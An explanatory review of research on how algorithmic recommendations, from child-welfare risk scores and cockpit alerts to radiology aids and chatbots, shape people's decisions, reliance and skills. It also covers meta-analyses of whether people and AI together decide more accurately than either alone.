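# How algorithmic recommendations change people's beliefs, values and abilities in decision-making

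## What is an algorithmic recommendation, and what can it change in the person who receives it?

An algorithmic recommendation is a score, label, ranking or piece of advice that a computer gives to a person who still makes the decision. A judge setting bail may see a score for the risk that the defendant will not return to court. A radiologist may see a box around part of an X-ray, and someone thinking of leaving a job may ask a chatbot for advice. Much of the early research on how people use such recommendations studied pilots and plant operators. The field now also covers courts, hospitals, welfare offices and conversations with language models.

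A recommendation differs from a fully automated decision, which takes effect without human involvement, as when a camera reads a number plate and the system issues a fine. It also differs from a task that a person delegates, as when a pilot lets the autopilot maintain level flight and only monitors it. In practice, these distinctions are not sharp. A clerk who approves several hundred recommendations a day with a click decides in name only, and an office can push its staff towards this without changing any code. It therefore helps to consider the model, the people, the rules and the organisation together as one socio-technical decision system.

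The law sometimes requires a person to be involved in the decision. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in a Colorado child protection agency. They could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm alone decided, because that was legally and practically infeasible.

### From a family's records to the next record

Child protection is an unusually well-documented case. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which found that 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in this work. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, was the first to use them. Its hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener and a supervisor must decide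 whether to send an investigator, and the tool gives them a score from 1 to 20. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains how the score is produced. The details below describe Version 2, introduced at the end of 2018.

The model uses records the county already holds on the people named in the call, which cover earlier child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health services and births. Version 1 also used public benefits such as food assistance. The developers dropped the benefits data because those records had changed and no longer matched the data used to build the model, and they dropped most of the behavioural health fields for a similar reason. The score therefore leaves out some information because the records changed, rather than because of any view about what endangers children. Version 1 also ignored the allegation itself,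 which Version 2 takes into account. The Colorado model ignored the allegation too, because the text of incoming calls never reached the state's servers.

Nobody has a reliable record of which children suffer maltreatment, so the developers chose to predict an event that the agency does record, a court-ordered removal from the home within two years of the call. Version 1 also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped this second target because a high score could reflect only a custody dispute with many calls, and because reports to the hotline were the most racially disproportionate step in the process.

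Removal has its own weakness as a target, because the agency helps to bring it about. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes it as a proxy for long-term maltreatment, while the workers who use the score are looking at the child's immediate safety. Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the scores against hospital records to address the concern that such a model predicts the agency's behaviour. Children in high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital encounter for injury. The odds were 1.41 times as high for Black children and 1.89 times as high for the others, so the score is associated with injury in both groups, but less strongly among Black children. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Harm is a looser term than removal, and a screener who reads the score that way would misunderstand what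 the 2019 model estimated.

The developers had 82,211 records, one for each child on each call between April 2010 and July 2014. They kept only the 45,801 in which the agency had sent an investigator, so the model probably had little data on the kinds of families that screeners seldom investigated. They used LASSO, a statistical method that sets the weight of unhelpful variables to zero, which retained 126 of 451 candidate variables. The model's predictions are useful but far from certain. Given a randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed and another whom it did not, the model ranks the first child higher about 76 times in 100.

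The score is a rank from 1 to 20. Each step covers 5 percent of child-referrals, but the underlying probabilities rise very unevenly. In the Colorado tool, which used the same scale, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 meant 14 percent and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. Even at a score of 20, the model predicted that slightly more than half of the children would stay at home. The Colorado screen showed the percentage in a corner, but the workers appear to have talked only about the 1-to-20 score.

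Someone then has to set thresholds on the scale. In Allegheny, a score above 17 in a case with a child of 16 or younger puts the family under a high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default. A score below 11, with every child at least 12 years old, brings a recommendation not to investigate. The high-risk protocol applies to 24 percent of referrals and the recommendation not to investigate applies to 4 percent; staff have full discretion over the rest. Only 15 percent of children get one of the top three scores. The protocol presumably reaches a larger share of referrals because each referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child, which was also a choice. No statistical fact determines where the thresholds go, and moving one by a single point changes the default for a whole group of families. *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of the Allegheny tool, argues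 that such design choices can function as policy decisions.

Designers also choose how to display the score. In ordinary cases, screeners see it on a bar that runs from green to red, but in high-risk cases they see a written label instead and cannot tell an 18 from a 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that screeners using Version 1 sometimes saw incorrect scores because a fault made live database queries return zeros for some inputs.

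People follow the score less mechanically than the tool's design might suggest. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which had a similar tool. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and didn't account for the context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, though they didn't object to the tool in principle. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams of about five heard the full allegation read out before anyone looked up the score, which gave them a chance to form a view first.

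Office rules can make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. An Allegheny supervisor who does not want to investigate a high-risk case must override the default and justify this in writing. Other rules apply regardless of the score. Under Colorado law, a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history, and a long history does not justify one if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) note in *Computer Says No* that staff usually have no say in whether their office adopts such a system, yet they remain responsible for the decisions, and managers expect them to work faster and to check suggestions that they may only partly understand.

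Finally, the decision leads to an outcome. An investigation can end with no further action, with services or with a child in foster care, while a family that the agency screens out may never learn that anyone reported it. Either way, the contact goes on file. According to the developers of the Colorado tool, most of its predictive power came from household members' past involvement with child protection, so a decision about a family can change that family's later scores. This is a feedback loop, a process in which decisions shaped by a model become the data that train or confirm it. Such a loop can also occur when a model is retrained on the outcomes of decisions it influenced. This had not yet happened with Version 2 of the Allegheny tool, because the outcomes in its training data end on 31 July 2016, just before the first version went into use.

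### Four things that can change

The most immediate effect of a recommendation is on a single decision. For example, a screener who was inclined to leave a family alone sees a score of 19 and sends an investigator. To detect this effect, researchers compare decisions made with and without the aid, preferably assigning cases at random. Grimon and Mills did so for 4,681 children, showing workers the scores for some households and withholding them for others. This design measures effects on decisions well but can detect almost no change in the workers themselves, because the same pool of about 170 people handled both kinds of household. If months of using the scores had changed how they saw families, they would have judged the cases without scores differently too, and the comparison would not have shown that change.

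A recommendation can also change beliefs that last after it is gone. Suppose the screener sees many high scores for families with a relative in jail and comes to think that having a relative in jail is itself a sign of danger to a child. She may still think so when the system is down. To detect such a change, researchers must test screeners on new cases after removing the system and compare them with a group that never had it, because while the recommendation is on the screen, a person who believes it looks the same as one who merely goes along with it.

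A recommendation may also change how much weight people give to competing goals. When child-welfare screeners investigate a harmless family, they intrude on it needlessly, but if they fail to investigate a dangerous one, a child may die. Suppose two screeners each make ten mistakes in a hundred cases. The first investigates eight families needlessly and misses two children in danger, while the second investigates two families needlessly and misses eight children. Both are equally accurate, so measuring accuracy, with or without the aid, would not reveal that a risk score had shifted a screener from the first pattern to the second. To detect that shift, researchers need to ask for the risk estimate and the decision separately, then check whether people act at a different level of risk than before.

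Ability is the slowest of the four to change. Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a person once had, because a machine now does the task. A beginner who never acquires the ability has a different problem, though their employer may not notice the difference. An afternoon's experiment is unlikely to detect deskilling, so a study has to follow people for months, measure what they can do unaided at the start and end, and compare them with colleagues who worked without the aid. Their performance with the aid may rise during this time, which is one reason an organisation could overlook the loss.

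### Following too much and too little

Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the recommendation. Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation when the person would have been right alone, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct recommendation and being wrong alone. Parasuraman and Riley, in a paper on how operators use automation, call over-reliance "misuse". Both definitions depend on what the person would have decided alone, which ordinary office records do not contain. A screener who investigates a family with a score of 19 may have made up her mind during the phone call, before she saw the score, so a record that her decision agreed with the score is only weak evidence that she relied on it.

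Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a screener who sees a low score may not follow up a caller's worrying remark. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's wrong advice despite information that contradicts it. For example, the screener may send an investigator because the score is high, even though the file shows that the damaging record belongs to someone else. Because omission errors come from not looking for information and commission errors from not weighing the information available, a remedy for one may not help with the other.

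Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, or that is known to be better than their own judgement. Some researchers use the term more narrowly, for people who turn away from a tool after seeing it err. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on the two tendencies has mostly used different tasks. Studies of automation bias come largely from cockpits and diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the right answer. Studies of algorithm aversion tend to ask for forecasts, such as sales or a student's later performance, where every adviser is bound to be wrong some of the time. This difference may partly explain the contradictory findings about whether people trust machines too much or too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn against treating every departure from a risk score as a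 mistake, since risk is only one of the things a screener has to consider.

For numerical judgements there is a standard measure of reliance, which comes from research on advice between people. The participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. Then

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a caseworker first estimates the risk at 40, receives advice of 60, and settles on 50. The weight she gave the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway towards it. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight would be 1.25 if she had overshot to 65, and −0.25 if she had moved away to 35. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

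With this measure, a researcher can show two groups the same number, tell one that it comes from an algorithm and the other that it comes from a person, and compare the weight each group gives it. Aversion can then be defined precisely as giving the algorithm less weight. But the measure does not show whether following the advice was wise. In the example, the caseworker moved too little if the true value is 60, but should not have moved at all if it is 40.

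### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The classic argument for expecting a loss of ability predates all of these tools. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plants and flight decks where a computer did the routine work and a human operator stood by for abnormal conditions. The designer automates whatever can be automated, perhaps because operators are unreliable, and leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

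Taking over requires skill, and skill deteriorates without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Yet the operator takes over when something has gone wrong and unusual actions are needed, which requires more skill than average from someone who has had less practice than average. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have.

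Watching is no easier. Citing vigilance research, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear what standard the operator should use to check them.

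She recommended that operators take hands-on control for part of each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practise on simulators. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and on observation, without an experiment of its own, and mostly concerns tasks that operators have handed over to automation. She briefly extended her argument to advice, writing that an operator who follows a computer's instructions reacts more slowly and less coherently than one who works out the steps, and gets no practice in being "intelligent". It is unclear how far this applies to caseworkers, because they still decide every case. Grimon and Mills think that the score may have spared workers from searching through a family's history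 and left them more attention for the current allegation. If so, Bainbridge's argument would imply that workers get worse at searching but not at weighing allegations, which they still practise every morning.

Bainbridge also gives a reason why skill loss is hard to measure. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Anyone who takes over without this preparation will do badly at first, however skilled they are. A poor result in the first minutes after a recommendation disappears therefore doesn't prove deskilling, and studies of professionals who lose their decision aid have to allow for this.

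## When do people follow a machine's advice, and when do they reject it?

Bainbridge expected people to do a poor job of monitoring a machine that rarely fails. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran experiments on this with NASA's Ames Research Center, to see whether people with an imperfect aid make mistakes that people without one would avoid.

### Simulated flights with an imperfect aid

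Their clearest comparison, published in 1999, used 80 students instead of pilots. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The main task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. Students also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could fail and told them the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

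Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). These are omission errors, and since both groups had the same gauges and the same events, the aid probably made students less watchful. Students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions (65 percent), although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six. There is no comparison rate for these commission errors, because the other group had no instructions to follow, but that group's near-perfect record on the unannounced events suggests the gauges weren't hard to read.

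The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94 percent reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but they estimated about 82 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. That feeling correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. However, the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been justifying mistakes they had already made. The aid also improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A manager who looked only at these totals would see the improvement but miss the new errors.

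Professional pilots also sometimes follow automated advice that is wrong. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays, on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes similar trials on a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

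These trials had no group without the alert system, but Aviation Today also reports a study by other researchers that compared equipment. In that study, 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists.

People can make a commission error because they don't check the other instruments, because they check them and decide the computer is more likely to be right, or because they look straight at a contradicting gauge without taking it in. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Asking people whether they checked a recommendation is therefore unreliable, even when they answer honestly.

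### Aversion and appreciation

Other researchers found that people reject machines even when they would do better to follow them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast things such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Participants then chose whether their payment would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Before choosing, each participant saw forecasts from the model, the person, both or neither. Those who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in a model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite several other studies in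 which people punished algorithms more than humans for errors.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave participants identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or people, and measured how far participants moved their answers towards it. The tasks included estimating a number from a photograph and forecasting the popularity of songs. Lay participants moved further when they believed the advice came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked researchers to predict this result, and the researchers expected the reverse.

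These findings are compatible because the participants had seen different things. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had not seen the model perform also tended to choose it, but those who had watched it err became averse to it. So people seem to start with a fairly high, perhaps unrealistic, opinion of algorithms and to lose it when they see mistakes that any forecaster would make.

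Whether people prefer an algorithm's advice also depends on the alternative. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for the algorithm's estimate was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate than when it was another person's. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be people's ordinary attachment to their own opinions.

Results also depend on how participants respond. Staking a payment on one forecaster is an all-or-nothing choice, whereas participants who revise an estimate can give the advice partial weight. Suppose a woman moves her estimate 30 percent of the way towards advice from a person and 40 percent of the way towards the same advice from an algorithm. On Logg and colleagues' measure, she appreciates algorithms. But if the algorithm is much more accurate than she is, she is still relying on it too little, and she might well keep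 her own estimate if she had to choose one outright, so the same person can show both appreciation and aversion.

The cockpit results are more consistent with this pattern than they first appear, because an error can lower someone's reliance on a machine only if they notice it. The students were busy with a demanding joystick task and weren't told when the aid made mistakes, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's record and asked them to judge it.

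### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
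|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the machine's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

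These gaps are very large, but they compare right suggestions with wrong ones. The radiologists never read the images without a suggestion, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly alone. Radiologists disagree about BI-RADS categories even when working unaided. A wrong category doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. With only 27 radiologists at three levels of experience, the differences between the levels are less certain than the overall effect.

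### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Unlike a cockpit alarm or a BI-RADS label, a chatbot will answer almost any question, fluently and with reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from offloading, in which people hand a defined task to a tool such as a calculator and keep reasoning about the rest.

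Shaw and Nave gave participants seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

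In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without a chatbot answered 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. Those with a chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent right when it was faulty. They opened the chat on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed correct advice 93 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent of the time. Participants with a chatbot were 77 percent confident on average, compared with 65 percent for those without one. Those who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

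The 80 percent figure overstates over-reliance because the faulty chatbot gave an answer that tempts people anyway. Participants without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong, so many people who followed the bad advice would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. Faulty advice led to about 14 fewer correct answers per 100 questions.

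Surrender is also hard to tell from persuasion in these data. Shaw and Nave infer surrender mainly from the fact that participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, but people who thought over the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would produce the same pattern. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be sensible, and nothing in this experiment told participants that the chatbot was often wrong.

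*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, preprint) examines whether people who receive AI advice still admit that they don't know an answer. In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The questions were chosen because the model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong, so the results don't measure how accurate chatbots usually are. Several stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, though all of those tested failed on one of them.

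In the first experiment, people declined to answer 6 percent of the questions when they had access to the chatbot and 36 percent when they did not. The live model had sometimes failed to respond, so a replication used stored wrong answers. In the replication, people declined 3 percent of the questions with the chatbot and 44 percent without it. In the later experiments, some groups earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and earned nothing for declining.

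| Experiment | Declined, no payment: without AI → with AI | Declined, with payment: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 36% → 6% | not tested |
| 1b: replication with stored answers | 44% → 3% | not tested |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at every question | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4: advice appeared without being requested | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

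In the pooled groups without payment, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5 percent without the chatbot to 9.2 percent with it. The fall was this large mainly because of the choice of questions. But people with access to the chatbot answered more questions and still got fewer right, so some must have given up a correct answer they already had or would have reached. In the groups without payment in the second experiment, access to the chatbot raised confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

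Sensible delegation may partly explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the advice was usually wrong. The participants did not know that someone had picked the questions to defeat the chatbot, and a person whose chatbot is normally right on other questions has some reason to trust it on these. Participants who were not paid were also no worse off giving a wrong answer than saying "I don't know". But even when a wrong answer cost money and "I don't know" cost nothing, people with the chatbot said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. They also deferred to the chatbot much more than people usually defer to a human adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's estimate. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as sharply when the chatbot's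 advice is usually correct.

### What changes how far people rely on advice

People rely on algorithms more when a task is hard. In *Humans Rely More on Algorithms than Social Influence as a Task Becomes More Difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked participants to estimate the size of crowds in photographs. As the task got harder, participants relied more on advice labelled as an algorithm's, relative to advice from other people. The evidence from the simulated flights suggests the opposite, since the students who found the task easy made more commission errors. But that is only a correlation, and obeying the aid without checking may have made the task feel easy.

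Checking a machine competes with other work for people's attention. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found that people often missed an automated monitor's failures when they had several tasks to do at once, but detected them well when they had only the monitor to watch. An aid may also free less attention than its designers hope. Skitka found that students with the aid thought the flights just as difficult as students without it did, and kept the symbol on its target no better.

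Shaw and Nave's second experiment gives little evidence that time pressure has the same effect as workload. About half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. They opened the chat on 50 percent of questions, compared with 54 percent among people without a limit, and followed wrong advice about equally often (72 and 75 percent). The time limit did lower accuracy. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, 12 percent of answers were correct when it was faulty, compared with 20 percent without the limit. Anyone who ran out of time was marked wrong, though, and opening a chat takes some of the 30 seconds, unlike following a recommendation already on the screen. A limit of this kind may therefore discourage people from consulting the chatbot as well as from thinking.

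People's early experience with a system can determine how much they trust it later. In experiments with automated aids, a failure affected people's checking more than a run of successes did, which is in line with Dietvorst and colleagues' results. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, which may have made them more willing to follow the system's advice. But people can notice a tool's errors and still follow its good advice. In the third of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants learned after each question whether they had answered correctly, and earned money for correct answers. They rejected faulty advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often (92 percent compared with 88 percent).

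De-Arteaga and colleagues' distinction between checkable tasks and forecasts may explain why Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned the model. Anyone who doubts an answer to the bat-and-ball problem can redo the sum. However, Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment, so their experiment can't show which of the two had the effect. The combination also didn't remove the harm, since participants who received both answered 45.5 percent of questions correctly when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 64.2 percent when they had no chatbot.

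Payment on its own had a smaller effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. In the third experiment, it lowered the average number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and raised correct answers among people with the chatbot from 11 to 16 percent. It made no difference to accuracy among people without the chatbot, so the gain probably came from trusting the chatbot less.

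The findings on accountability are mixed. Among the glass-cockpit pilots, varying how accountable they were for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which making people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors. Skitka also found, in a follow-up with 144 students, that pairs made about as many errors as people flying alone.

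Whether people rely on an algorithm may also depend on their audience. Aghazadeh and colleagues reason that managers who must justify a figure to others may rely on an algorithm because it looks objective, but might avoid it if they expect the audience to focus on its known error rate.

Expertise helps people recognise bad advice, as the very experienced radiologists showed, but it can also make them dismiss good advice. In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experience also protects against some kinds of error better than others. Mosier and her co-workers found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors, perhaps because years of reliable automation had given them little reason to look for problems it missed. General reasoning ability and attitudes to AI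 matter too. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed faulty advice less often, and people who trusted AI more followed it more often.

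## Does adding a recommendation make decisions more accurate?

When people follow some recommendations and reject others, the effect on accuracy depends on which ones they reject. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic tool separately judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases:

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 600 |
| Only the tool | 200 |
| Only the doctor | 100 |
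| Neither | 100 |

The doctor alone is right 700 times. She would be right 800 times if she always followed the tool, and 900 times if she could always tell which of them was right. Suppose she follows the tool in 90 percent of the 200 cases where only the tool is right, and in 70 percent of the 100 where only she is right. Including the 600 cases where both are right, she then makes 600 + 180 + 30 = 810 correct decisions. This is complementarity, in which a person and a machine together decide better than either does alone, though here they get only ten more cases right than the tool would.

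Complementarity requires the doctor and the tool to make different errors. If the tool were right in every case where she is right, she could never improve on it. She also needs some ability to tell which of them is wrong. If she followed the tool in 90 percent of disagreements, regardless of who was right, she would make 600 + 180 + 10 = 790 correct decisions, and no fixed rate would take her above the tool's 800. Her gain comes from her overrides, the decisions where she departs from the recommendation. In the example she makes 50 overrides, of which 30 are correct and 20 are wrong. Cases where only the tool is right are twice as common as cases where only she is right, so she has to be twice as likely to override wrong advice as right advice just to match the tool.

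Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that a person using a tool is more accurate than the tool alone exactly when the person's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. The proof assumes that the tool is more accurate than the person and that the person never departs from an answer on which both agree. They also counted overrides in seven clinical studies in which doctors gave their own answer before seeing the tool's advice. In three of the studies, doctors using the tool were more accurate than either the doctors or the tool alone. In the other four, the tool was more accurate than the doctors, who made more wrong overrides than correct ones. Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, overrode a simulated tool correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Endoscopists judging video clips of bowel lesions overrode a real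 tool correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, and did better than the tool.

In the four failures, doctors seem to have overridden the tool too often, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer. Doctors who had been wrong rejected the tool's correct advice 59 to 84 percent of the time, according to counts by Campagner and colleagues. The researchers call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong tool discourages people from correcting it. But doctors who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice 85 to 91 percent of the time, so they were still correcting the tool.

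### The average over many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To pool results measured on different scales, the researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

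This comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing the results. An office has to decide beforehand whether to rely on its staff or on the tool.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and participant pool, and equally accurate AI systems, for three tasks, including classifying images of birds and detecting fake hotel reviews. The table shows the results for these two tasks alongside those from two of Campagner and colleagues' clinical studies.

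| Task | People alone | Tool alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The losses may have a simpler explanation. A person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems, and if people lean towards their own view regardless of the tool's quality, they lose little accuracy when they are the better judge and a lot when they are not. But that habit can't explain the gains, because following advice at a fixed rate gives an accuracy between the person's and the AI's, as in the opening example. The people who classified birds must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong.

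The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (g = 0.19), but this estimate rests on only 34 comparisons and is compatible with no gain. The difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who create something can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

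Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. This may be because confidence ratings vary in quality. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which every AI was right 66 percent of the time, but some AIs' confidence ratings were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The better the ratings were at this, the more often participants outperformed both the AI and their own unaided answers.

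Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone, and in these the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so the agents may have made unnoticed errors. Still, the two analyses agree closely despite sharing almost no studies.

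The update offers another explanation for the contrast between deciding and creating. Generative AI did much better than people in decision tasks but about as well in creative ones. Combining people and AI may therefore look worse for decisions partly because the AI is usually stronger there, so a person's contribution is more likely to lower the result.

### Radiologists and the machine's probabilities

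*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined what goes wrong when a skilled person has a good tool, which these averages don't show. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals and estimated the probability of each abnormality. With each X-ray, they saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results), both, or neither. The AI had only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with reference answers from five chest specialists.

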